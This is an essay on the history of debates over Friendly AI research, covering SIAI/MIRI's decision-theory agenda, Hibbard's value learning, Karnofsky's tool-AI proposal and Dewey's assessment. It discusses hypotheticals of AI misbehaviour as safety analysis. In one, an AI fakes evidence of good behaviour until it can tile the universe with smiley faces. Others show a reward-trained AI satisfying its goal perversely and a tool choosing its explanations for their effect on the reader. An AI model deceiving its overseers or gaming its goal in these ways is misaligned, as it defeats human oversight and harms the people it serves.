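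Supporters of formal work answered the point about fuzzy values. In a LessWrong discussion of a remark by the computer scientist Stan Franklin that "proofs occur only in mathematics", one participant explained that the proofs would show that an AI kept whatever goal its designers had given it, not that it was friendly. Another suggested proving narrower properties, such as correct behaviour in simplified test worlds, the absence of certain security holes and resistance to single-bit errors. These replies do not address Goertzel's worry about computing power, since a system simple enough to prove things about might not be intelligent.

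Goertzel wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids, and to study their thinking and their ethical behavior, instead of seeking a proof. Theory would come out of these experiments. Humanity would then know far more when deciding whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He expected machines to learn human values mainly by interacting with people. He also thought delay would do harm, because people were dying of diseases that advanced AGI might help to cure.

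One LessWrong reader suggested that SIAI's supporters imagined a program with a sound decision theory at its core, while Goertzel imagined something partly like a person, which might grow up to be reasonable. Another reader replied that thinking of an AI as human-like does not make it so. Goertzel's experiments could help settle the question, provided the early systems behaved like the later ones.

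His opponents also saw value in experiments. In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a later LessWrong discussion, a defender of the institute's programme agreed that a prototype would be immensely valuable for thinking about safety, but said that none existed and that it seemed imprudent to neglect the subject until one did. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, gave a reason for starting early. He said that engineers who write autopilot software need guarantees about what the system will do, so they use a very different architecture from the one they would choose if they only wanted to solve the problem with little design effort. He called the analogy imperfect. Autopilot engineers also know what an aircraft is and what it should do, which is the kind of knowledge Legg thought was missing.

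### Whether the existing theory was good enough

Even someone who wanted to begin with theory could doubt that decision theory was the part that needed work. In December 2010 a LessWrong commenter wrote that the world already had a decision theory good enough to automate 99% of jobs, "if only we knew how to implement it". A project aimed only at machine intelligence would therefore concentrate on implementation rather than on adjusting decision theory to handle proofs about self-improving systems.

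The commenter gave no basis for the figure of 99%, but the general claim is plausible. In the medical example, the rule for choosing an action fits on one line. A program that did the doctor's whole job would also have to read scans and notes, estimate many probabilities and search through possible plans, and a better account of Newcomb's problem would not help with any of these tasks. If the program could include or omit each of 20 tests and treatments, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, before it considered their sequence.

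The commenter was defending SIAI's priorities. Another participant had classed work on self-modifying agents as general AI research, with no special bearing on friendliness. The commenter replied that such work would make little sense for anyone who only wanted a working machine, and that Yudkowsky had put it at the top of his list for safety. The observation also supports the argument from differential benefit. If ordinary AI projects can manage with the standard theory, improving it will do little to speed them up.

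A practitioner could accept all this and still think the priority mistaken. If the standard theory is enough for nearly every job, the people who solve the implementation problems will probably build the first powerful machines, using whatever theory they already have. They would have no use for a safety result that applies only to a different kind of agent. SIAI's researchers could reply that jobs are a poor test, since few require workers to rewrite their own minds or deal with someone who can predict their choices. The theory's defects might appear in a machine that could do either, even though it had performed well at every earlier task.

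### Progress that outsiders could measure

Critics also asked how anyone would know whether the theorists were making progress. In the comments on *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, the reader who had challenged Nesov's reading list named vision, control, language processing and automated theorem proving as practical problems on which the mathematics might have proved useful. LessWrong had very little discussion of such problems or of progress towards solving them. The reader warned that without a defined problem and a measure of progress, the site risked becoming "a mathematical social club, or worse, a probability based religion".

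The reader agreed with Nesov that defining the goal was important but thought that researchers should study a problem and try to solve it at the same time, as academics do. The reader argued that people could judge an answer to the Friendly AI problem only by whether they found it convincing, and so proposed being convinced as a measurable target. Researchers might define this mental state and build an AI that provably pursued nothing except bringing it about.

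But an AI can convince people of something false. Earlier in the exchange, the reader had acknowledged the danger of manipulative answers, but argued that a machine only had to be more trustworthy than a human to be worth consulting. A machine that resembled a decent person was not enough for Nesov. He doubted that humanity itself could hold on to its goals in the long run, and he wanted a system that could do so through "quadrillions of incompletely understood self-modifications". No vision or language benchmark tests for that, and nobody in the exchange, including Nesov, offered a test that did.

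Yudkowsky's 2008 essay drew similar complaints. One reader compared his plan to a man's plan to write the Great American Novel by quietly paying attention all his life and then writing it. The reader added that someone who never produces anything others can evaluate is safe from public criticism. Another participant replied that the approach sounds much better if a bad novel could destroy the world. A second critic wanted either a formal definition of "Friendly" or a quantitative argument about the dangers, but did not ask for code. Yudkowsky directed readers who wanted definitions to his description of coherent extrapolated volition and an old draft, neither of which was a formal definition.

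The question affected people's career choices. In January 2011 someone about to start a doctorate in computer science asked LessWrong which areas of AI were useful to study. The student had a background in computational linguistics and had planned to work on extracting knowledge from the internet by unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data. Yudkowsky's warnings that general AI research might do more harm than good had made the student reconsider. The student wanted a topic that would help Friendly AI and on which one person or a tiny team could make measurable progress within a few years.

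One participant pointed to Nesov's reading list and recommended developing the kinds of decision theory discussed on LessWrong, but named no thesis-sized problem. Another saw no reason to avoid narrow AI, because a program with a fixed, limited purpose does not raise the hard problem of giving a machine a lasting, general one. A third disagreed, arguing that a narrow program could still be dangerous if reckless people acted on whatever it produced. To show that a program can produce results its users don't understand, this participant described an electronic circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Five of its 37 logic gates were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working when they lost power, and the experimenter could not explain why.

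The most concrete suggestion was data compression. A program that predicts its data well can store it in less space, so the size of the compressed file measures how good its predictions are. A sceptic objected that this score can improve without progress towards intelligence, because much of the compression of a textbook comes from common patterns in English, which a program can exploit without understanding the subject. The defender replied that a compressor meant for every kind of data would have to learn more general patterns, but accepted that few people were pursuing this route. Language models, which learn by predicting text, later made the idea look much better than it did in that thread.

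A blunter participant said Friendly AI was to real AI research what telepathic contact with aliens was to real spaceflight. This participant advised the student to go ahead with computational linguistics and machine learning, which had a substantial chance of producing something useful and would teach transferable skills. For someone who needed results within a few years, this was better advice than anything the decision theorists offered. But it answered only half of the student's question, because the participant didn't claim the work would help with safety.

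### Teaching human values by example

In a 2001 paper, *Super-intelligent machines*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines might learn what people value from examples, as they learn to recognise speech and faces. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values. These more complex machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not, and so would learn to make people happy.

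Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether such an AI, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, so it would not mistake a picture for a happy person when no human would.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with classifying them as the designer would want. A superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling human, but it might still count both as smiles because nothing in its training examples had ruled that out.

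Even in a very small case, labeled examples can leave many possible concepts. An image of four pixels, each black or white, can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the images, 2⁶ = 64 of these ways still agree with every label and differ only on the six images the learner has not seen. Yudkowsky's example was a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of that number, which is too many for any realistic set of examples to narrow down to one.

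A learner therefore has to prefer some ways of generalising to others. This preference is called its inductive bias. Yudkowsky told a story, which he said might or might not be true, to show how this can go wrong. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new pictures, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

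The second set of 100 photographs could not reveal the mistake because it had the same flaw. Statistical guarantees about a learner's future accuracy assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. That assumption failed for the program in the medical example, which learned from a specialist clinic's records and overestimated the disease in ordinary patients. It would fail on a much larger scale for an AI that became superintelligent, because the AI would create situations that had never existed when people labelled its examples.

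Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, had already argued that greater intelligence would not help. A neural network the size of a galaxy, given the same photographs, could have learned the same wrong concept. While the AI was weak, it could not make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have corrected it for counting them as smiles. Once it could make them, the vast number of "smiles" it was producing would outweigh the trainers' frowns.

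Hibbard (2006), replying under the same heading, said the attack relied on a primitive algorithm that he had never proposed. He described reinforcement learning as a general way of stating a problem that many algorithms might solve, including undiscovered ones. He accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency for imagining a system clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human. Hibbard argued that people constantly rely on shared classifications to understand each other, and that the consensus on what counts as a human is very clear. He said a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn that consensus if its reinforcement rewarded agreement with people.

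By then Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition. In a 2004 paper he proposed two interacting learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by human agreement. The other would learn how to act, reinforced by human happiness as the first process recognised it. In the 2006 exchange he added other safeguards. The machine would treat a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people. It would average happiness over people, so that it had no incentive to change their number, and would give extra weight to unhappiness. He did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly for ever, and thought that making this "more likely" was about the best anyone could do.

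Yudkowsky thought the revision did not solve the problem. A machine reinforced by human agreement would need a concept of agreement, and tiny speakers chirping approval might fit that concept as well as people do. He also argued that a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough. A powerful AI with the goal of producing real smiles could get more of them by fixing people's faces in place than by making people happy.

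Hibbard was right that a capable learner can pick up human categories that nobody has defined, as deep learning systems have since confirmed. But a machine that can predict how people would classify something does not necessarily have the goal of following their classification. Hibbard dealt with this by stipulating that the machine would be reinforced for agreeing with people, which Yudkowsky said he did not know how to specify. Yudkowsky's criticism gives no special support to decision theory, because an agent with a flawless decision procedure would still pursue molecular smiley faces if its utility function counted them as smiles.

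### Ideal reasoning and limited computers

An agent that cannot work out the probabilities of outcomes cannot maximise expected utility. The calculation takes one line for a Bayesian network with two variables, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard.

His argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause contains three variables or their negations. Give each variable a probability of one half of being true, add a node for each clause, and add a last node that is true only if every clause is true. With *n* variables,

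P(last node is true) = (number of assignments that satisfy every clause) / 2ⁿ

The clauses "x or y or z" and "not-x or not-y or z" each rule out one of the eight possible assignments of true or false to x, y and z, so an assignment chosen at random satisfies both with probability 6/8. If no assignment satisfies all the clauses in a puzzle, the probability is zero. A program that could always compute this probability quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

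Approximating the probabilities is also hard. An estimate guaranteed to be within, say, 10% of the true value must still distinguish zero from any positive number. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even estimating a variable's probability to within a fixed error smaller than one half, which is a looser guarantee, is NP-hard in general when some of the other variables have known values.

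In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Cooper's result and Dagum and Luby's result still hold, because neither depended on the hypothesis. They imply that a method that was fast on every network would make P equal to NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. Whether P equals NP is still unknown. Claims that inference must take exponential time lose their support if they assumed the hypothesis, but the refutation does not make inference fast. A method that takes 2^√n steps is faster than exponential,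 yet with 10,000 variables it would still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real networks have a structure that makes them easy. The practitioners argued that nobody could count on such structure for a machine reasoning about the whole world. Legg, who regarded the Bayesian answer as the correct one, remarked that a full Bayesian treatment often "turns into a total mess" and that a few tricks from classical statistics could do nearly as well with a fraction of the complexity.

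In the discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the institute's defender argued that solutions which assume unlimited computing power were still worth finding, because they would probably give significant insight and were easier to develop without a working machine. The defender's example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine would ever play it, but by 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon could describe a program that would play perfectly if given unlimited time. Another participant asked what chess had to do with AGI. Shannon did have an advantage, since everyone already knew the rules of chess and what counted as winning, while Nesov thought Friendly AI mainly lacked a corresponding definition.

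Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, questioned whether the Bayesian ideal was the right thing to approximate. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), he described himself as a former believer in Bayesian methods, which start from a prior probability for every hypothesis and update it as evidence arrives. He used "frequentist" loosely to mean any non-Bayesian method, especially one whose guarantees do not depend on choosing the right prior.

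A standard argument for Bayesian methods is the complete class theorem. Roughly, it holds that for any non-Bayesian way of making decisions, there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt replied that the theorem does not show how to find a good method. He said many Bayesian methods are terrible because their priors are terrible, and he would rather have a method close to the best one overall than a Bayesian method far from it. He also gave the example of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a limited set of measurements. There, he said, a standard frequentist technique finds the exact answer efficiently, while the Bayesian calculation is intractable.

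His favourite alternative was online learning. Suppose a gambler can see the bets of a billion other people before each horse race. The gambler starts by giving everyone equal weight, spreads the bet according to the weights, and after each race cuts the weight of those who lost, with bigger cuts for bigger losses. If each race costs a bettor between 0 and 1, a standard result limits how much worse the gambler does, on average, than the best of *N* people over *T* races:

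average shortfall per race ≤ √(ln N / 2T)

With a billion people and 10,000 races, the limit is about 0.03. It holds even if an opponent fixes the races to make the gambler lose. The gambler needs no prior belief about horses, only one good bettor to follow. Steinhardt noted that for one measure of error, this kind of procedure is the same as Bayesian updating.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had no objection to using such algorithms, and that he would probably have tried the same technique himself in the example about recovering a list of numbers. He wanted Bayesian theory as a background explanation of why a method works when it does. He also asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would deal with a self-improving AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy. In his scenario, the AI then realises that it can fake the evidence of its good behaviour until it is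 able to cover the universe in tiny smiley faces.

Steinhardt thought this a bad test, because nobody could judge whether a method passed it without relying heavily on vague arguments. He expected an agent of roughly human intelligence to cope with changes of context, though another reader pointed out that humans often fail to. He nevertheless sketched a solution in which the AI could always ask its programmers for a small fixed penalty, say 0.001 units of utility, and would do so whenever it was seriously uncertain. Yudkowsky's rough idea was similar, though the two men's theories of statistics were further apart. His AI would learn a utility function and use the expected value of the information to decide when to ask.

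The betting guarantee does have the weakness Yudkowsky pointed out. An average shortfall of 0.03 over 10,000 races allows a total loss of about 320 units, which a gambler can survive, but an AI might do irreversible harm with its first serious mistake. Steinhardt replied that Bayesians face the same difficulty. For any simple rule describing how actions lead to outcomes, a slightly longer rule agrees with it up to the present and then attaches an enormous penalty to the next action. A Bayesian gives the longer rule a low prior probability, but in Steinhardt's view this hides the assumption that such a penalty is unlikely without justifying it.

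Steinhardt also argued that frequentist methods had solved many problems, including some that Bayesian ones could not, and that usefulness alone did not make any tool a universal standard. Yudkowsky agreed that usefulness was not enough. He replied that neural networks had also solved many problems, but "it doesn't make them good epistemology" or a plausible guide to how designers should think about an AI's reasoning if they wanted to avoid disaster. He would give up the Bayesian standard only if its main theorems were refuted and a rival survived the same scrutiny. He would count it against a theory of reasoning if it gave wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. By that criterion, no practical success of machine learning could show that he had chosen the wrong theory, though it could show that people could build powerful AI without it.

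## Doubts from people who shared the worry about AI risk

Legg and Goertzel objected as builders of AI, but other critics had no AI project of their own to defend. These critics thought the danger was real, or at least deserved serious study, and still doubted that work on decision theory was the best response. They included Wei Dai, who had helped invent the theories in question, and two people who advised donors on what to fund.

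### Stages without tasks

In December 2010 a LessWrong contributor asked whether anyone could "taskify" Friendly AI, meaning break it into pieces definite enough for someone to start work on. People can do this for making a peanut butter sandwich because others have made one before. With an unsolved problem, nobody knows beforehand whether it can be done, and the contributor thought history makes success look too likely because people remember the problems that researchers solved. Mathematicians, for example, had worked since ancient Greece on whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) without getting close to an answer.

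The contributor could roughly imagine a list of tasks for building AGI. The list might start from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, but programmers had begun to approximate it. Friendliness seemed to have no such starting point. Even getting a machine to recognise humans as beings that matter appeared to require knowing how the machine worked inside.

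A supporter of decision theory replied with the staged plan described earlier, which starts with decision theory, moves on to human preferences, and ends with an efficient algorithm and the data it needs. The critic agreed that this would be a way forward if researchers could finish every stage before an intelligence explosion. But the critic saw no list of tasks for any stage after the first, and wrote that a research programme is "only as strong as its weakest link".

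Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of completing the decision theory and a 10% chance at each of the three later stages, given success so far. The whole plan then has a 0.05% chance of working:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Raising the first figure to 90% only brings the total to 0.09%. But a finished decision theory might also make the later stages easier to understand. If the work that raised the first figure also doubled each of the others to 20%, the total would be 0.72%, more than fourteen times the original. Supporters were betting on this second effect, but neither side could show whether it existed.

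The critic also argued that almost any basic science could help indirectly. Solid-state physics, for example, might yield cheap technologies that meet people's needs and calm political unrest. Armies in a calmer world might take more care with AI, which would leave more time to find a safe design. The comparison is a little unfair, since the decision theorists at least meant to work on the machine itself. Physics also had thousands of researchers already, so one more would add less. But the critic was right that being close to the subject does not make a plan likely to succeed. The critic added that if the later stages ever looked tractable, academics would probably take up the decision theory unprompted.

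Someone replied by comparing Friendly AI to the atomic bomb, saying that nobody knew how to split an atom in 1939, yet six years later atomic bombs had killed enormous numbers of people. The critic looked up the history and found that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called hopes of useful atomic power "moonshine". This persuaded the critic to put less trust in experts who dismiss a future technology, but it did not settle the argument about tasks. Chemists had in fact split uranium atoms by the end of 1938, so physicists in 1939 had an experiment to repeat and quantities to measure. The critic thought Friendly AI lacked both.

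Another participant proposed that researchers use neuroscience to work out human values and how humans reason about ethics, then automate that reasoning, apply it to the values, and give the result to an AGI as its goal. The participant thought this plan contained many concrete tasks. Others doubted that neuroscience could find a usable theory of ethics in people's brains, since most people's views about the nature of morality are confused.

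The critic preferred to emulate the brain of a trusted and very intelligent person. A defender of Friendly AI answered that the groundwork for emulation already received a thousand to ten thousand times as much money as Friendly AI. The defender guessed that the world spent $1–2 million a year on Friendly AI, while a single supercomputer used partly to simulate brain tissue had cost about $100 million. A sceptic of emulation pointed out that engineers seldom copy nature whole, and gave the example that aeroplanes were not made by scanning birds. The sceptic predicted that if anyone got a scanned fruit-fly brain working, somebody would enlarge it 10,000 times and hack it into something useful long before a human emulation was ready.

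The most direct answer came from someone in SIAI's visiting fellows programme, who said that a group there had lists of hundreds of problems and was turning them into a roadmap. The group had not published the lists, partly out of caution about security and public relations. It also did not know which problems needed solving or whether it had phrased them correctly. A former fellow remembered trying to start such work earlier and mostly meeting the view that people should leave thinking about friendliness to Yudkowsky.

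SIAI later conceded much of the point. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that newcomers who became convinced of the problem often asked first for the technical research agenda, much of which the institute had not yet explained. He also thought that much of it should stay secret. The institute eventually published an agenda, which the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* announced to people interested in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of the later stages the critic had asked about was getting a machine to learn human values. The agenda called this problem vital, but described existing work on it only as attempts to start making progress.

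### Wei Dai stops most of his work

Wei Dai came up with updateless decision theory, one of the proposals that LessWrong's decision theorists hoped would replace the standard theory. After a 2011 workshop on routes to advanced AI, he wrote that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. The only safe topics he could see within Friendly AI were ethics and metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress. He did not think more money or staff would help either one much.

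Dai thought a careless developer might also need a decision theory that was "right enough", at least for an AI that did not imitate the brain. This contradicted the differential-benefit argument, which held that decision theory would help careful developers much more than careless ones. He saw reason to think that AIXI, for example, would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and he believed the people trying to make it practical had not noticed. If so, LessWrong's decision theorists might help those people fix it. Few others were trying to get decision theory right for AI, so the LessWrong group's choices could make a real difference to how soon a dangerous machine arrived.

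Dai wanted whole brain emulation, or some way of making people more intelligent, to come first. Even with decision theory completely solved, he thought so many problems would remain that a Friendly AI built without such help had only a tiny chance of success. His argument can be put as a sum:

P(good outcome) = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the probability that AI built from scratch arrives before emulation, *a* is the chance of a good outcome if it does, and *b* is the chance if emulation comes first. If *p* is 50%, *a* is 1% and *b* is 30%, the overall chance of a good outcome is 15.5%. If research on decision theory doubles *a* to 2% but also speeds up AI, so that *p* rises to 54%, the overall chance falls to 14.9% and the research does harm.

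The conclusion depends heavily on *a*. The workshop's report put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. With that figure in place of 1%, the same doubling and speed-up would raise the total from 22% to about 29%. Dai noticed he was much more pessimistic than the workshop's participants and asked whether he should move towards their estimate or they should move towards his.

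It also depends on *b*, and another decision theorist in the discussion disagreed with him about its value. Emulated researchers might get thousands of subjective years to work on Friendly AI, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years before emulation. But careless AI researchers could run as emulations too. Unless a cautious group controlled most of the emulations, everyone would speed up together. If *b* is only 3%, and *a* again starts at 1%, the research in the example raises the total from 2% to about 2.5%.

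Dai replied that the race after emulation would at least be fairer. Before emulation, a Friendly AI project needed a large lead because its task was much harder. Afterwards a small lead might be enough, and a group that dominated emulation would have no strong reason to rush into building AI. His opponent answered that such a group might rush anyway out of "natural stupidity", and that developing some theory beforehand could help make delay respectable.

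The opponent also said that nobody could separate decision theory from Friendly AI, since decision theory had clarified what beliefs and decisions are, and so where to look for an agent's preferences. The opponent warned that if everyone stopped, they would lose by default. Dai said he meant a pause only until emulation arrived or was close. The opponent suggested that researchers eventually work without publishing, but thought the existing ideas were still too weak to be dangerous. Dai thought secrets were very hard to keep, and that a researcher who could not publish would do better to study strategy or metaphilosophy. He later argued that an AI would itself have to learn to do philosophy.

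Dai's fear conflicts with the taskification critic's complaint. If decision theory was too remote from any working machine to help Friendly AI, it was probably also too remote to help unfriendly AI. Dai's worry applies mainly to a future in which somebody builds AI from an explicit theory of good decisions, as Yudkowsky hoped would happen.

### Karnofsky and AI as a tool

People repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess SIAI. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He considered reducing extinction risks a promising cause for donors, but he thought SIAI's work would probably have no effect, and that if it had one, it would make catastrophe more likely.

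Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that SIAI had built a vastly superhuman AI, had an apparently airtight argument that its utility function was friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He thought that switching the AI on would still have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. He quoted a comment by Dai about cryptography, where researchers often prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security, even though the field has had decades to improve its methods. Karnofsky added that the AI's model of the world might also have flaws that showed only after it had changed its surroundings. In his experience, complex plans usually failed without feedback, and this plan allowed no trial run.

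Karnofsky's alternative was a "tool", an AI that informs people and does not act. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool uses the data it has to work out which action would best achieve some aim, then presents that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives in a form people can understand. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, and so leave the execution out.

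In the medical example, a tool would show the doctor an expected cost of 5 with treatment and 9.2 without it, and how both figures would change for a patient with different preferences. An agent would instead order the drug itself. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from the question-answering "oracle" that SIAI's writers had discussed, which they usually pictured as an agent locked in a box. A tool would not want anything and so would have no reason to deceive anyone. A very capable tool might also help researchers think about friendliness well enough to make all earlier work on it obsolete.

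Karnofsky considered several ways tools might turn into agents. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it. One that improved its own code could stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce another tool. Someone might build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals, but Karnofsky doubted that anyone so reckless would stop to use a theory of friendliness. He thought security measures were the right defence against such people. He thought some of SIAI's work was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet, and he put the chance above 90% that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

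Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and somebody still has to write the program. Karnofsky had sketched one that loops through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. Hard problems have too many possible actions for that, so a program has to search selectively, and what it finds depends on the details of the search as well as on the aim. Computer scientists needed about 15 years of mathematics and programming to get from a proof that some Rubik's Cube positions need 20 moves to a method that solves every position in at most 20. A tool that could outdo them would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be much less like Google Maps.

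Yudkowsky also worried about the reporting step. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which no human can read. Programmers could make the AI look for plans that people understand, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. In his example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI accurately reports that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

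Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to select its explanations in this way, so the example does not refute his definition, but it does show how much the definition depended on the word "explain". He replied in the comments that ordinary software routinely presents its results in a form people can understand, since Google Maps does not reason as people do and still produces a readable map. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict people's film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its creators had good displays for seeing why it recommended a film, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

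Yudkowsky also denied that a preference for tools would make SIAI's work useless. He argued that a team building a safe tool would need mostly the same people, because it would still have to build a model of the world and find the human user within it. The team could skip only the problems of self-modification, and only if the tool did not rewrite itself. This is a good defence of employing specialists in AI safety, but a weaker one of putting reflective decision theory first, because self-modification was Yudkowsky's main reason for doing so.

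Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, argued that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and said that until recently it had mostly built a community of supporters because it lacked the money and people for a serious research team.

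By 2013 the institute, now MIRI, had turned to technical research. That year its leaders met with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser said the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably some "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI. Amodei asked whether a vision system trained as a neural network would be unsafe inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one if it only formed beliefs, but he was nervous about learned components that chose actions, especially changes to the AI itself.

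Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later a project could add it, so safety might not have to be there from the start. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of rescuing a careless project 30 years later by showing its developers a set of results. If he was right, and Muehlhauser was right about the likely route to AGI, MIRI's theory would matter only if MIRI or a similarly cautious team built AGI.

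Karnofsky changed his mind about much of this. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that he had taken experts' lack of interest in SIAI as a sign that they had strong counterarguments, probably about tools and agents. He then got to know AI researchers and saw how they received *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the same dangers. He found no such counterarguments, and no AI researcher who used his distinction between tools and agents. He had also learned that reinforcement learning might make an agent easier to build than a tool, and that deep learning made it very hard to see why a program reached its answer. He still thought tools had some potential, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

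Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no existing field had the relevant expertise on these risks. He had come to advocate funding work on them, which is not the same as endorsing decision theory. The plan he later described to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, had four parts: alignment research (making AI systems pursue what people intend), standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI lab, and information security. He has since joined Anthropic. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of things going well at about 50%, even if people remain reckless.

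### Dewey's assessment for Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, funded MIRI in 2016 but expressed strong reservations about its research. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave his own view of those reservations. Dewey had been a research associate at MIRI when it was called SIAI, and his 2011 proposal for agents that learn their utility function was part of the case for theory.

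Dewey assessed what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, research that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Decision theory was one of its four main topics, so his numbers apply to the whole programme, not to decision theory alone. The other three topics were how an AI should form beliefs about a world that contains the AI itself, how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that would take too much computation to work out, and how an agent can trust a more powerful successor without simulating it.

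Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for MIRI's research. In the version he found most convincing, people who do not understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and even a small mistake might be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design errors could lead to disaster, but he doubted that MIRI's research would prevent those errors.

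| Question | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| Will the work apply to early advanced AI systems? | about 25% |
| Would it help significantly if it matured and little other alignment research were done? | about 20% |
| Is other research, especially learning to reason from humans, more promising? | about 75% |
| Would it help significantly, given the other research? | about 10% |

The low figure for applicability came mostly from the lack of precedents. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. One could perhaps describe a neural network as an approximation to some ideal reasoner and still learn nothing about how it might fail. Much of his remaining 25% came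 from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017.

He also gave weight to the opinions of AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own technical advisers, to review five of MIRI's papers. The reviewers thought the work had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical research, although some found individual results novel and impressive. They had mostly described the papers accurately, and AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build a machine that accepts correction. This made it less likely that the reviewers had simply been put off by MIRI's unfamiliar writing style or its position outside universities.

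Dewey thought more highly of MIRI's decision theory as philosophy than as AI research. He was fairly sure it was a very significant step forward in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously thought so. It had few advocates among philosophers too, which he blamed on poor communication. He couldn't explain AI researchers' lack of interest that way, because he knew of no comparable group of AI experts who had studied the work closely and endorsed it.

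He preferred an alternative that drew on the work of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, so that a harmful decision would require a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system would also learn to check with people in unfamiliar situations. It would not have to imitate human judgement perfectly. Christiano argued that a machine with even a vague understanding of people could predict that they would not approve of being killed, and that a roughly correct machine would ask what to do and accept the answer.

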